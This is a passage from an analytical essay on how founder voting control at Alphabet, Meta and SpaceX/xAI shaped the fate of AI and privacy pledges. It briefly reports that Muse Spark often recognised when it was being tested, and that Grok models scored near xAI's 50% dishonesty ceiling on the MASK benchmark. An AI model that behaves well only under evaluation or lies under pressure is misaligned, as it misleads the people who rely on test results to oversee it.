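In March 2018 Gizmodo revealed that Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a letter to Pichai saying that Google should not be "in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. The contract was reportedly worth $9 million to $15 million, but internal emails had predicted that such work could grow to $250 million a year.

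A week later Pichai published Google's AI Principles. They included four kinds of application that the company would not pursue:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, or other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technologies whose purpose violates widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

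Pichai said that Google would still work with the military on such things as cybersecurity, training and search and rescue.

In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. It said it could not be sure that the work would fit its principles, and that it lacked some of the required security certifications. This is some evidence that the pledge was expensive to keep, though Google might well have lost the competition anyway.

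The founders do not seem to have wanted the pledge much. The New York Times reported in May 2018 that Brin had discussed Maven at length with Page and Pichai. Brin told staff he thought it was better for peace if the world's armed forces worked with international companies like Google rather than only with nationalistic defense contractors. The pressure for the pledge came from employees, most of whom had few or no shareholder votes but could threaten to leave.

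### The end of the list

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the principles with a shorter version without a list of forbidden applications. Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI lab Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the change in a blog post. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that countries were competing to lead in it, and that democracies should lead. They also wrote that companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together on AI that protects people and supports national security. The new principles still promise human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

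The argument about general-purpose technology is partly reasonable. Google wrote the 2018 list when an AI system usually did one job, and a chatbot's "main purpose" is hard to define. But Google could have rewritten the ban to cover uses instead of technologies.

Human Rights Watch objected that Google had abandoned its own red lines. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-leader of Google's AI ethics research, told Bloomberg that the company would probably now work on technology that can kill people. The Alphabet Workers Union complained that Google had consulted neither its employees nor the public. By then staff had less power to object than in 2018. In April 2024 Google had fired about 50 people after protests against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government.

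Google's military work has grown since the change:

- **July 2025:** The Pentagon awarded Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.
- **December 2025:** The Pentagon made Google's Gemini the first model on GenAI.mil, an AI platform for its staff.
- **April 2026:** Reuters, citing The Information, reported that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models in classified work for any lawful government purpose. Hundreds of employees had asked Pichai to refuse such work.
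- **May 2026:** The Pentagon named Google among several companies that would supply AI for its classified networks.

The April agreement reportedly states that the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It gives Google no veto over the government's lawful decisions. Anthropic had already fallen out with the Pentagon over similar limits.

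The withdrawal of the list does not explain all of this. Google signed the Nimbus contract in 2021 and joined a large Pentagon cloud contract in 2022, while the list was in force, and the list would not have forbidden a chatbot for office work. The April agreement is much harder to reconcile with the list. Some internal restraint may survive. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that Google had left a Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, though the company had officially cited a lack of resources.

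### Did Page and Brin act, allow it or stay away?

Nobody outside the company knows whether Pichai consulted the founders in 2025, whether the board voted, or whether either founder objected in private. Neither founder signed the announcement or is known to have criticized it.

Brin had returned to Google to help develop Gemini. In a leaked memo later in February 2025, he urged Gemini staff to work about 60 hours a week because the "final race" to human-level AI was under way, and complained that Google's products had too many filters. Page has been much less visible. Alphabet's board told shareholders in 2026 that both men "continue to deeply oversee the company's strategy", but it was defending their extra votes at the time. The board's executive committee, which consists of Page, Brin and Pichai, did not meet in 2025, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*.

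The founders most likely allowed the change. No investor was campaigning against the list, and no shareholder could have removed them for defending it. Keeping the pledge would have cost them little relative to their wealth, so they probably either placed little value on it or cared more about something else, such as winning the race Brin described. They may also have come to think the pledge was wrong. Brin's comments in 2018 suggest he had never agreed with it.

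The founders' voting control did not protect the pledge from Google's own managers, because the founders apparently did not want to overrule them.

### DeepMind's ethics board and its bid for independence

DeepMind, a London AI lab, had already tried to limit how Google could use its technology when Google bought it in 2014. Press reports said that DeepMind's founders had insisted on an ethics board. Hassabis, one of those founders, confirmed this to the journalist Steven Levy in 2015 and said the sale agreement also barred military or intelligence use of DeepMind's technology.

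Google never published a list of the ethics board's members. In 2019 the magazine 1843 reported that if DeepMind built artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most tasks), a separate legal agreement would give the board control of it. There is no public record of the board stopping anything.

DeepMind's leaders also spent years seeking a legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control such powerful technology. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks, and that a council made up mostly of Google executives would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work. The lab had little bargaining power because it depended on Alphabet for money and had lost £477 million in 2019. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group.

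Nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter in May 2024 asking the company to end its military contracts, according to Time. Nine months later, Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the end of Google's ban on weapons. He may have had good reasons to change his mind, as the world had changed a lot since 2014. But he had been the obvious person to hold Google to the terms of the sale, and by then he was one of its senior executives. The editors of The Times and The Sunday Times were in a similar position when they supported releasing Murdoch's company from its undertakings.

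### The late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro

A smaller dispute in 2025 concerned a pledge that Google says it never broke. At the White House in 2023, Google promised to publish reports on significant new models, including safety test results. In Seoul in May 2024, it and 15 other companies promised to be open about how they assess the risks of their most advanced models, including any role for outside testers.

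Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document that normally describes a model's tests and limits. A Google product manager told the news site TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", that the company had already tested the model for safety, and that the card would follow when the model became generally available. Google published a six-page card on 16 April. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology called the documentation "meager" and saw it as a sign of a race to the bottom on safety.

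In August, 60 British members of parliament signed an open letter organized by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping the commitments and that outside testers, including the UK government's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

A three-week delay is minor compared with withdrawing a pledge, and the Seoul text set no deadline. The word "experimental" is more troubling, because Google decides when to use it. The public could already use the model, so any risk from it had already begun. Murdoch's promises had a similar gap for editors who resigned. Nothing suggests that the founders or any investor contributed to the delay, which looks like an ordinary result of rushing to keep up with competitors.

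### How other shareholders vote

Alphabet's shareholders vote regularly on a proposal to give every share one vote. The proposal received 30.7% of the votes in 2023, based on the totals in Alphabet's *2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2023), and 30.6% in 2025, according to results republished by the financial data site Equibles. In June 2026 it received 31.1%.

Alphabet does not publish results by class of stock. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* therefore estimates what other shareholders wanted by assuming that every Class B share voted with the board, and then removing those votes. These are its results for the proposals closest to AI safety and control:

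| Proposal, June 2026 | Support, all votes | Estimated support without Class B |
|---|---:|---:|
| One vote per share | 31.1% | 95.9% |
| Report on oversight of AI data use | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Report on data privacy | 6.0% | 18.5% |
| Formal AI oversight by a board committee | 3.7% | 11.5% |

The estimate of support for equal voting is probably a little high, since some Class B holders other than the founders may not have voted with the board. But removing only Page's and Brin's votes still leaves support at about 79%. The investors who proposed equal voting put outside support at 98% in 2025.

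All of the AI proposals would have failed even without the Class B votes. Outside shareholders want more power over Alphabet, but most did not vote for closer oversight of its AI. More than four-fifths of the outside vote opposed or abstained on the privacy proposal, which specifically mentioned Project Nimbus. Some shareholders may have thought the proposals badly drafted or unnecessary, and none of the proposals asked Google to restore its list. Still, these results give little reason to think that dispersed owners would have defended the weapons pledge.

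The investors behind the committee proposal said that in October 2025 Alphabet had removed civil and human rights from the written duties of its board committees. The board replied that all directors oversee AI, including its human rights risks. As evidence of Alphabet's record, the board pointed out that the company had been one of the first to publish AI Principles, in 2018. The board did not mention that Google had since deleted the list of things it would not do from those principles.

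## Meta: one person's majority, and pledges on privacy and open AI models

Unlike Google's founders, Mark Zuckerberg controls his company, Meta, by himself. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. In April 2026 he had 60.8% of the votes and about 13.5% of the stock, according to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026). He is also chairman and chief executive, so there is less doubt than at Google about whether the controlling owner was involved when the company changed its position.

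If keeping a pledge cost Meta $10 billion, Zuckerberg would bear about $1.35 billion of it. He owns nearly all of Meta's ten-vote shares, which generally lose their extra votes when sold, as Alphabet's do. Based on April's figures, he could sell about 110 million shares, almost a third of what he holds, before losing his voting majority.

Eleven of Meta's 12 directors count as independent under Nasdaq's rules, but Zuckerberg's votes are enough to elect all of them each year. Although he must act in the stockholders' interests as a director, he is "entitled to vote his shares in his own interests" as a stockholder, according to a company filing quoted by the Daily Dot.

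In May 2026 a proposal to give every Meta share one vote received 26.5% of the vote. In *Meta AGM Results* (2026), the newsletter writer Mr. CorpGov estimated that it received 85.2% when Zuckerberg's shares were excluded. He also estimated that, without those shares, 32.9% supported a report on how Meta oversees its use of data for AI, and 21.3% supported a proposal on data protection and chatbots. The pattern is much the same at Alphabet.

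### The 2016 plan for non-voting shares

In December 2015 Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, pledged to give away 99% of their Facebook shares, which would eventually have ended his majority. The following April the board proposed giving every shareholder two new non-voting shares for each share they held. Facebook's general counsel defended the plan in *Preserving Founder-Led Structure to Focus on the Long Term* (Stretch, 2016), arguing that it would encourage Zuckerberg to stay and keep the company focused on his long-term vision.

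In 2016, Zuckerberg had 53.8% of Facebook's votes and 14.8% of its stock, according to Fortune's *Facebook’s Board Wants to Keep Mark Zuckerberg From Strong-Arming His Successor* (2016). He could have sold all his new nonvoting shares and cut his stake to about 4.9% without losing any votes. If the company had then lost $10 billion in value, his part of the loss would have been about $490 million instead of $1.48 billion.

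In return, a committee of three outside directors obtained limits on his control, which St. Louis Trust, an adviser to wealthy families, summarized:

- His ten-vote shares would become ordinary ones within a set period after his death, disability or departure as an executive.
- During that period, a senior officer whom he had chosen in advance would cast his votes.
- He would also convert the shares if his family ever held less than half of that class.
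- He could take up to two years' leave for government service without triggering the conversion.

St. Louis Trust thought the terms a big improvement, but warned that they made it "virtually impossible" to dismiss him for cause.

Shareholders approved the plan in June 2016 (Griffith, 2016, *Facebook Investors Approve Mark Zuckerberg’s Three-Class Share Structure*). Zuckerberg had enough votes to pass it alone. Investors sued to stop it, and their court filings included text messages in which Marc Andreessen, who is still on the board, advised Zuckerberg while serving on the committee that was negotiating with him.

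Zuckerberg was due to testify on a Tuesday in September 2017, according to BNN Bloomberg. He dropped Facebook's plan to create new shares the Friday before. He said Facebook's shares had risen so much that he could pay for his philanthropy and keep control "for 20 years or more" (South China Morning Post's *Facebook drops plan to create new shares*).

The lawsuit kept the gap between Zuckerberg's voting power and his ownership stake from widening, but the plan's limits on his control after he left were dropped with the plan. The 2021 charter changed only the company's name, according to H2O's *Amended & Restated Certificate of Incorporation of Meta Platforms, Inc*, a law school casebook. Zuckerberg can therefore quit as chief executive and keep his voting majority, and he can leave his ten-vote shares to his descendants. At Alphabet, a founder's extra votes end no later than nine months after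 the founder's death.

If Meta's ten-vote shares ever carry less than half of all votes, its directors will switch to staggered three-year terms. Outside shareholders would then need two annual meetings to replace most of the board. Meta's long-term pledges also depend partly on Zuckerberg's heirs, who have made no promises.

### What Facebook promised about WhatsApp

In February 2014, Facebook agreed to buy WhatsApp, a messaging service with about 450 million users, for $19 billion. WhatsApp collected very little data and carried no advertising. Jan Koum, who had founded it with Brian Acton, told users that nothing would change for them. Zuckerberg said publicly that Facebook would not change how WhatsApp used its users' data. In April, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, warned both companies that WhatsApp would still have to keep its privacy promises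 after the sale.

In August 2016 WhatsApp announced that it would share users' phone numbers and some information about their activity with Facebook, partly to improve Facebook's advertising. Existing users had 30 days to opt out of having their data used for advertising, but they could not opt out of the sharing entirely. Privacy groups complained to the FTC, which brought no case over the change. Pressure from European regulators, however, led Facebook to pause the sharing in Europe within months.

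In 2014, while the European Commission was reviewing Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp, Facebook said twice that it could not reliably match WhatsApp accounts to Facebook accounts automatically. The Commission later found that this had been technically possible at the time and that Facebook staff knew it. In May 2017 it fined the company €110 million, roughly four days of Facebook's 2016 profit. Facebook said the errors were unintentional. The approval of the purchase stood, because the Commission had also considered what would happen if the accounts could be matched.

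The pressure for the change came from inside Facebook, which had paid a great deal for a service that earned almost nothing. Facebook was already extremely profitable, and no investor was campaigning for the change. Acton and Koum were best placed to object. Koum sat on Facebook's board, and both men's contracts let them collect all their remaining stock early if Facebook began making money from WhatsApp without their consent. Acton told Forbes in 2018 that when he raised this clause, Facebook's lawyers replied that the company was only exploring ways to make money. He did not sue, and he left in 2017, giving up about $850 million in stock. He said, "I sold my users' privacy to a larger benefit." Koum announced his departure in April 2018, after disputes over data and encryption, according to the Washington Post.

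Like the editors whom Murdoch eased out, the two founders had a protection that belonged to them, not to the users. If the company had broken its promise, the founders would have been paid, but the company would not have had to reverse what it had done.

David Marcus, a senior Facebook executive, called Acton's account unfair. He wrote that Zuckerberg had given WhatsApp unusual independence and supported end-to-end encryption, which prevents even the company from reading messages. WhatsApp finished introducing this encryption in 2016 and still uses it. Facebook kept its promise about the content of messages but weakened its promise about the data around them. The promise of no advertising lasted until June 2025, when Meta announced ads in a part of the app separate from private chats.

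### The privacy order and the shareholders' suit

In 2011, before Facebook bought WhatsApp, the FTC accused it of telling users they could keep information private and then repeatedly making that information public. The resulting order, final in 2012, required Facebook to get users' permission before sharing their data beyond their privacy settings, so breaking its privacy promise would now violate a legal order.

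In March 2018, newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained people's Facebook data. Facebook later said the number affected could be 87 million. The FTC concluded that Facebook had violated the 2012 order, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion (Claims Journal, 2025). Based on his present stake, Zuckerberg's share of that would be about $675 million.

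The FTC also tried to change how Facebook made decisions by requiring an independent privacy committee on the board and making Zuckerberg personally certify compliance every quarter. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, objecting that it left Facebook's business model alone and protected its executives too broadly. Today only an independent nominating committee can recommend who joins or leaves the privacy committee. This makes it harder for Zuckerberg to punish a member, but his votes still decide who sits on the board.

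Shareholders sued the directors on the company's behalf in April 2018. They alleged that the board had failed to make Facebook obey the 2012 order, and had later agreed to the $5 billion payment to shield Zuckerberg from personal liability. The defendants denied all the allegations. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026) reported that the suit originally sought at least $7 billion.

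The trial opened on 16 July 2025, after four failed mediations and sworn pretrial testimony from 26 witnesses, including Zuckerberg. The two sides settled the next morning, before he had to testify in open court. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), written by lawyers for both sides, states that Meta would receive $190 million, less legal fees. The $190 million is less than 4% of the FTC penalty and equals eight or nine hours of Meta's 2025 revenue.

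The settlement also took away Zuckerberg's authority to decide on directors' potential conflicts of interest. Other terms strengthened protection for staff who report privacy violations and tightened the rules for executives' share sales. A judge approved the settlement in April 2026.

State governments have since imposed a much larger cost. In August 2026 a federal judge approved payments of about $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states and several other US jurisdictions (Mealey's, *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL*, 2026). The states alleged that Meta had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict young people and misrepresented the risks. Zuckerberg's part of the payments is about $2.3 billion.

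Outsiders could therefore make broken promises expensive, though usually years later. The FTC and the Delaware plaintiffs also gained some influence over procedure, but neither took away any of the votes Zuckerberg uses to choose the board. Dispersed owners might have replaced the chief executive after a $5 billion penalty, though the replacement might not have cared more about privacy.

### From open Llama to closed Muse

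Meta's best-known AI commitment was to openness. In July 2024 it released Llama 3.1 with its weights, the numbers learned in training that anyone needs to run the model. In an accompanying letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Zuckerberg argued that developers want models that no supplier can take away. He added that Meta could afford to give its models away because it did not make its money by selling access to them.

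He also made an argument about safety. Outsiders can examine an open model for faults, and openness keeps a few companies from holding all the power. He thought that large institutions could use their greater computing power to hold off people who misuse small amounts of it. He concluded that open models would be safer than the alternatives. (The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of the term, says that Llama's license is too restrictive to qualify.)

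Zuckerberg never promised to release every model. In April 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would hold a model back if its abilities changed so much that releasing it would be irresponsible. His July 2025 letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, was therefore less of a reversal than it seemed to many readers. He wrote that AI far beyond human ability would raise new safety concerns, and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He gave investors other reasons the same day: some models were becoming too large for most people to run, and sharing them might mainly help competitors.

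In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first of its Muse models, without publishing its weights. People could use it through Meta's app and website, and selected developers could connect to it through a private preview. Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

Closing a model can be a real safety measure. A company cannot recall weights once it has published them, and anyone who has them can retrain the model to remove its refusals. If the company runs the model itself, it can watch for misuse, cut off a user or fix a fault. Meta's terms for Llama banned military use, but in November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had built a tool on the model, and Meta could do little about it. A few days later, Meta made an exception to the ban for US national security agencies and their contractors.

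The 2024 letter and the closed release can also be consistent. Openness may make weak models safer, because more people find their faults, while making very strong ones more dangerous. But a lab that closed a model for this reason could name the dangerous ability that ruled out an open release. In its launch announcement, Meta described Muse Spark's risks as within safe margins for how it was being deployed, and did not present the closed release as a safety decision.

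Commercial motives explain the timing better. Llama 4 had disappointed developers in April 2025. Meta then invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI, hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new AI lab, and offered some researchers very large pay packages. Giving away the resulting models would have made that money harder to recover. Safety was probably part of the reason, but outsiders cannot tell how large a part. Zuckerberg did not need to convince anyone else at Meta.

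The older Llama weights are still in circulation, and Zuckerberg cannot take them back. That irreversibility makes an open release dangerous, and it also makes the release an unusually credible commitment, though only for models already released.

### Who has the last word on a dangerous model

Meta published its safety policy, the *Frontier AI Framework*, in February 2025, as it had promised in Seoul the year before. The framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta described how these might lead to catastrophe, and sorted models by how much they would help someone cause one.

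| Risk level | How much the model helps | What Meta said it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | It would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of the scenarios | Stop development and limit access to a few experts |
| High | It gives significant help, but not enough to carry one out | Withhold release and reduce the risk |
| Moderate | It gives no significant help | Release with suitable safeguards |

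The word "uniquely" matters because Meta's model no longer uniquely enables anything if a competitor has already released a model that gives the same help. Meta can defend this, since withholding its own model might then prevent very little harm. But the most careless lab then partly sets the standard for Meta.

Internal and outside experts advise on the risk level under Meta's framework, but senior managers decide, and no outsider can veto their decision. The board's audit and privacy committee oversees compliance for generative AI products, among many other duties, but this is a much weaker check than requiring the committee to approve releases. Since Zuckerberg is the senior managers' boss and chooses the directors, he has the final say in practice.

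In April 2026, Meta replaced the document with an *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, released alongside Muse Spark. The new version also covers the risk of people losing control of an AI system, and Meta promised to publish safety reports on its most advanced models. However, Meta can revise this version as freely as the last.

The release of Muse Spark was an early example of how such decisions work. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, found that the model recognized when it was being tested more often than any other it had examined. If a model behaves well only during tests, the results can look better than they should. Meta investigated and found early signs of an effect on a small number of tests, but decided that this was no reason to delay the release. That decision may well have been right, but Apollo could only report the problem and had no power to delay the release itself.

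Since 2020, Meta's Oversight Board, a body of outside experts, has been able to overrule the company on whether individual posts stay up, but it can only advise on general policy. In January 2025, Zuckerberg ended fact-checking by outside organizations in the United States and loosened the rules on hateful content. The board later complained that Meta had acted "hastily". Meta has no similar body with binding power over the release of AI models.

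In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accepted. Meta said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond what the law required.

### The projects that control has protected

The best argument for Zuckerberg's control is that he has used it to keep going when others would have stopped, and investors who stayed with him became very rich. In 2006 he turned down Yahoo's offer of about $1 billion for Facebook, although many of the people around him wanted to sell. *Mark Zuckerberg Controls Facebook and He Intends to Keep It That Way* (Griffith, 2016) cites that refusal, his purchase of Instagram and his patience in building mobile advertising as examples of what control had made possible.

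Reality Labs, the division that makes virtual reality headsets and smart glasses, is a more extreme case. It lost about $77 billion between 2021 and 2025. Meta's shares fell by 64% in 2022, and in October of that year the investment firm Altimeter Capital published a letter asking Zuckerberg to limit spending on the division to $5 billion a year. He cut thousands of jobs elsewhere in the company and slowed some other investment, but the division's losses kept growing. Meta waited until January 2026 to cut about a tenth of the division's staff.

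He has been just as stubborn about AI. Meta's capital spending reached $72.2 billion in 2025. In October of that year, the company lost $214 billion in market value because investors worried about the cost, according to a shareholder proposal in its 2026 proxy statement. Three months later, Meta forecast that it would spend $115 billion to $135 billion in 2026.

Zuckerberg can defend expensive projects against his own investors for years. In the keep-or-break model, these projects have a high *M*, the value he personally places on them. In pursuing them, he also fits Bebchuk and Kastiel's description of a controller who follows a personal vision at other people's expense. He has controlled a listed company for 14 years, longer than the benefits of dual-class stock usually last in the studies that find any.

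Encryption is the closest he has come to protecting a safety pledge in this way. In 2019 he promised to extend end-to-end encryption to all of Meta's private messaging. The American, British and Australian governments asked him to delay, because encryption makes it harder to find people who abuse children. Meta still made it the default for personal chats on Messenger in December 2023. People disagree about whether this improved safety, and some child protection groups think it reduced it. But Meta never made encryption the default on Instagram, and in 2026 it withdrew the option there, saying that very few people used it.

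A smaller example in AI is Voicebox, a model that could imitate a person's voice from a two-second recording. Meta announced it in June 2023 but withheld the model and its code because of the risk of misuse. This was a sensible decision at a time when Meta was releasing most of its research openly, but it probably cost the company very little. Zuckerberg has not yet stood by any AI safety pledge at a cost comparable to one year of losses at Reality Labs.

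## SpaceX and xAI: a controller whom only his own votes can remove

Elon Musk has warned about the dangers of AI since at least 2014, and he has more formal power over his AI lab, xAI, than Zuckerberg has over Meta's. SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, has owned xAI since February 2026 and listed on the stock market that June. Under SpaceX's charter, only the holders of a special class of shares can vote to remove him as chief executive, and he holds more than 90% of that class.

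Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada in March 2023 and released its chatbot, Grok, that November. In March 2025 he merged xAI with the social network X, formerly Twitter. SpaceX then bought the combined company in a deal that valued xAI at about $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026). Musk controlled both companies in each deal.

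### Counting Musk's votes

The Class A shares that SpaceX sold to the public carry one vote each. Musk and a few others hold Class B shares, which carry ten. Published figures for Musk's share of the votes range from about 79% to 85.1%, mostly because they count different things. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late draft of its prospectus, contains four of the five figures below.

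| Musk's votes | Date | What the figure counts |
|---:|---|---|
| About 79% | Before the listing (press reports) | Probably only shares he has fully earned |
| 85.1% | Before the listing | All his shares, plus 350 million he could buy with options |
| 84.4% | After the listing | The same |
| 82.4% | After the listing | All his shares, without the options |
| 82.3% | After the listing, if the banks buy extra shares | The same |

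The last two figures also use a slightly different count of other people's shares. SpaceX announced that the banks had bought all the extra shares, so 82.3% is the best figure for after the listing. *The SpaceX 424B Prospectus Is Free on SEC EDGAR* (2026), a blog post on orthogonal.info, reports that the final prospectus kept that figure. At $135 a share, the sale raised about $86 billion.

Every figure except the 79% includes 1.3 billion shares that Musk has not yet earned. He will own a billion of them outright only if SpaceX reaches a series of market values, the highest being $7.5 trillion, and establishes a permanent Mars colony of at least a million people. The other 302 million depend on market value and on data centers beyond Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year. He can already vote all of these shares, which carry about a fifth of all votes.

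Excluding shares he hasn't yet earned, Musk owns about 40% of SpaceX. If keeping a safety pledge cost the company $10 billion, he would bear about $4 billion of it, roughly three times what Zuckerberg would bear for the same loss at Meta. The usual complaint about controllers with tiny stakes therefore doesn't apply to him yet. But in the keep-or-break model, a large stake makes an expensive pledge harder to keep, and the award for data centers in space gives him another reason to build AI capacity quickly.

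Musk could also sell much of his stake without losing control. He agreed not to sell for 366 days after the listing. After that, based on the prospectus's figures, he could sell every share he has earned and still elect most of the board by voting the shares he has not yet earned.

### Removal and inheritance

Under SpaceX's charter, the *Restated Certificate of Formation* signed on 15 June 2026, Musk shall serve as chairman and chief executive "if willing." Removing him from either position, or from the board, requires a majority of the Class B votes in addition to any required board approval.

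Meta's directors could in principle dismiss Zuckerberg, although he could then replace them. SpaceX's directors cannot dismiss Musk, even for the few days that OpenAI's board removed Altman. "This provision is not common," Lucian Bebchuk, a critic of controllers with small stakes, told Wang and Binnie of Reuters. He said boards usually decide whether to remove a chief executive, and controllers rely on their power to replace the board.

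Musk has that power too. Class B holders elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, and his majority of all votes lets him choose the rest. As a controlled company, SpaceX also planned to do without a fully independent pay and nominations committee. One committee member is Antonio Gracias, whose investment firm leases computing equipment to xAI under contracts worth about $20 billion.

The charter has no sunset clause, whether based on time, death, departure or the size of Musk's stake. Class B shares generally become ordinary shares when their owner sells them, but they keep their ten votes each if they pass to a relative. Under the charter, relatives include parents, siblings, former spouses, descendants, nieces and nephews. Those relatives can pass the votes on in the same way, so the family could control SpaceX for generations.

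Musk's heirs would probably not receive the unearned shares, which depend on his continued employment. But if they kept all his other shares, without having to sell any to pay taxes, they would have about 78% of the votes. They would not inherit his job protection, because the charter gives it to Musk by name.

The charter would also let Musk leave his Class B shares to a trust run by professional trustees for a purpose he defines. He could model it on the Ochs-Sulzberger trust and instruct the trustees to protect a safety pledge, which would solve part of the succession problem. But nothing requires him to do this, and he could equally instruct them to prioritize Mars.

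### The investors' complaint and the company's answer

On 13 May 2026 the California state pension fund CalPERS and the comptrollers of New York City and New York State wrote to Musk, calling his plan the "most management-favorable governance structure ever brought to the U.S. markets" at such a scale. *‘It’s crazy’: SpaceX could set records as the least shareholder-friendly public company* (Tully, 2026) reported that they objected to the unequal votes, the removal rule, the lack of independent directors and the limits on lawsuits. They based the letter on press reports, and the public filing a week later confirmed every provision they had criticized.

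A second letter came on 9 June from the Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other large investors. The letter, *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), asked for one vote per share, or else for unequal voting rights to end within seven years unless each class of shareholders voted to extend them. The charter that SpaceX signed six days later included neither provision. (The letter gives Musk 88.4% of the votes after the listing, apparently a slip for 84.4%.)

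SpaceX's rules on shareholder lawsuits and proposals matter more for safety than they may seem to. Shareholders need 3% of the stock, worth about $53 billion at the listing price, to sue directors on the company's behalf. Funds run by Gracias hold about 3.8%, although Tully thought that only Musk would own enough. Most disputes between shareholders and the company must go to a Texas business court or, if another court refuses to send them there, to arbitration.

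To put most proposals to a vote, shareholders must also hold 3% of the voting shares and ask the holders of at least 67% of the votes for support. Everyone except Musk together holds less than a fifth of the votes, so anyone making a proposal has to ask him. At Alphabet and Meta, outside shareholders' proposals on AI oversight are defeated every year, but they at least reach a vote, which shows how much support they have.

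SpaceX defends Musk's control on fairly conventional grounds. It told investors that its takeover protections would discourage coercive or inadequate bids, and that bidders who had to negotiate with the board might offer better terms. It described Musk's leadership and vision as critical to its technology, and his large stake as an incentive to make the company succeed. It also warned that it might choose long-term projects over ones with a quicker return. The freedom to do so is the usual argument for dual-class stock.

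This argument has some historical support. Tian (2026), in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, points to Warren Buffett and Alphabet's founders, who used extra votes to fund decade-long bets that succeeded, but also to many companies where such votes let failure persist. SpaceX spent years on reusable rockets that many in the industry doubted.

None of this really explains the removal rule, since Musk's votes already stop any takeover he dislikes. The rule mainly protects him from his own directors, and from other shareholders if he sells most of his stock. It also helps give him a degree of control at SpaceX that he once said he wasn't seeking at Tesla, his car company. *SpaceX said to weigh dual-class IPO shares to empower Musk* (Gould and Ludlow, 2026) reports that in 2024, when he was asking for about 25% of Tesla's votes, he said the aim was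 "not so much that I could control the company, even if I go bonkers".

### Public benefit status and the late safety framework

In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking all labs to pause training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. He had incorporated xAI about two weeks before the letter appeared. xAI did not strictly breach the proposed pause, since the first Grok was weaker than GPT-4. Musk wrote at the time that the leading developers would ignore the letter. When he introduced xAI in July, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but thought a pause was unrealistic.

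xAI began as a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the public benefit corporation. It had given up that status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for allegedly abandoning its own public mission. xAI did not announce the change, and it became widely known only when CNBC reported it in August 2025. No outside investor is known to have asked for it. The legal effect was probably small, but a company that gives up a public commitment without telling the public makes its other commitments harder to trust. SpaceX's charter states no public purpose, only "any lawful act or activity".

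xAI's safety framework is easier to judge because it had a deadline. In Seoul in May 2024, xAI promised, along with Google, Meta and others, to publish a framework before the next AI summit, in Paris in February 2025. On 10 February, as the summit opened, xAI published an eight-page draft that applied only to models not yet in development. It promised a revised version within three months, but missed that deadline on 10 May and published the finished framework on 20 August.

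The August framework did set numerical limits, which many competitors avoid. For biological and chemical weapons, xAI said its models should answer fewer than one in 20 of the dangerous requests it tested. For the risk of people losing control of an AI system, it relied partly on MASK, which tests whether a model will contradict its own apparent beliefs under pressure. The dishonesty rate on that test had to be below 50%. xAI reported 43% for Grok 4, and up to 49% for Grok 4.1 that November.

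A numerical limit is easier for outsiders to check than a promise to take "appropriate" care. But this limit allowed a model to be dishonest in almost half of the tests, and the next model could be more dishonest without exceeding it. A test of lying is also a doubtful measure of loss of control.

xAI revised the framework again at the end of December 2025, a day before a California law began to require large developers to publish one and follow it. The company met the legal deadline after missing the one it had set itself.

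xAI was also late with its reports on individual models. It released Grok 3 in February 2025 and Grok 4 in July, both without a safety report. Researchers at competing labs called the Grok 4 release "reckless" and "completely irresponsible". Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities. xAI published results six weeks after the release. That delay was twice as long as Google's with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI did not call Grok 4 experimental.

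No shareholder could have forced Musk to hurry. The pressure most likely came from competition, since xAI had started years after OpenAI and Google and was trying to catch up. A controlling owner faces that kind of pressure as much as a hired manager does.

### What went wrong with Grok

Grok's public failures gave Musk several occasions to show how he would use his control.

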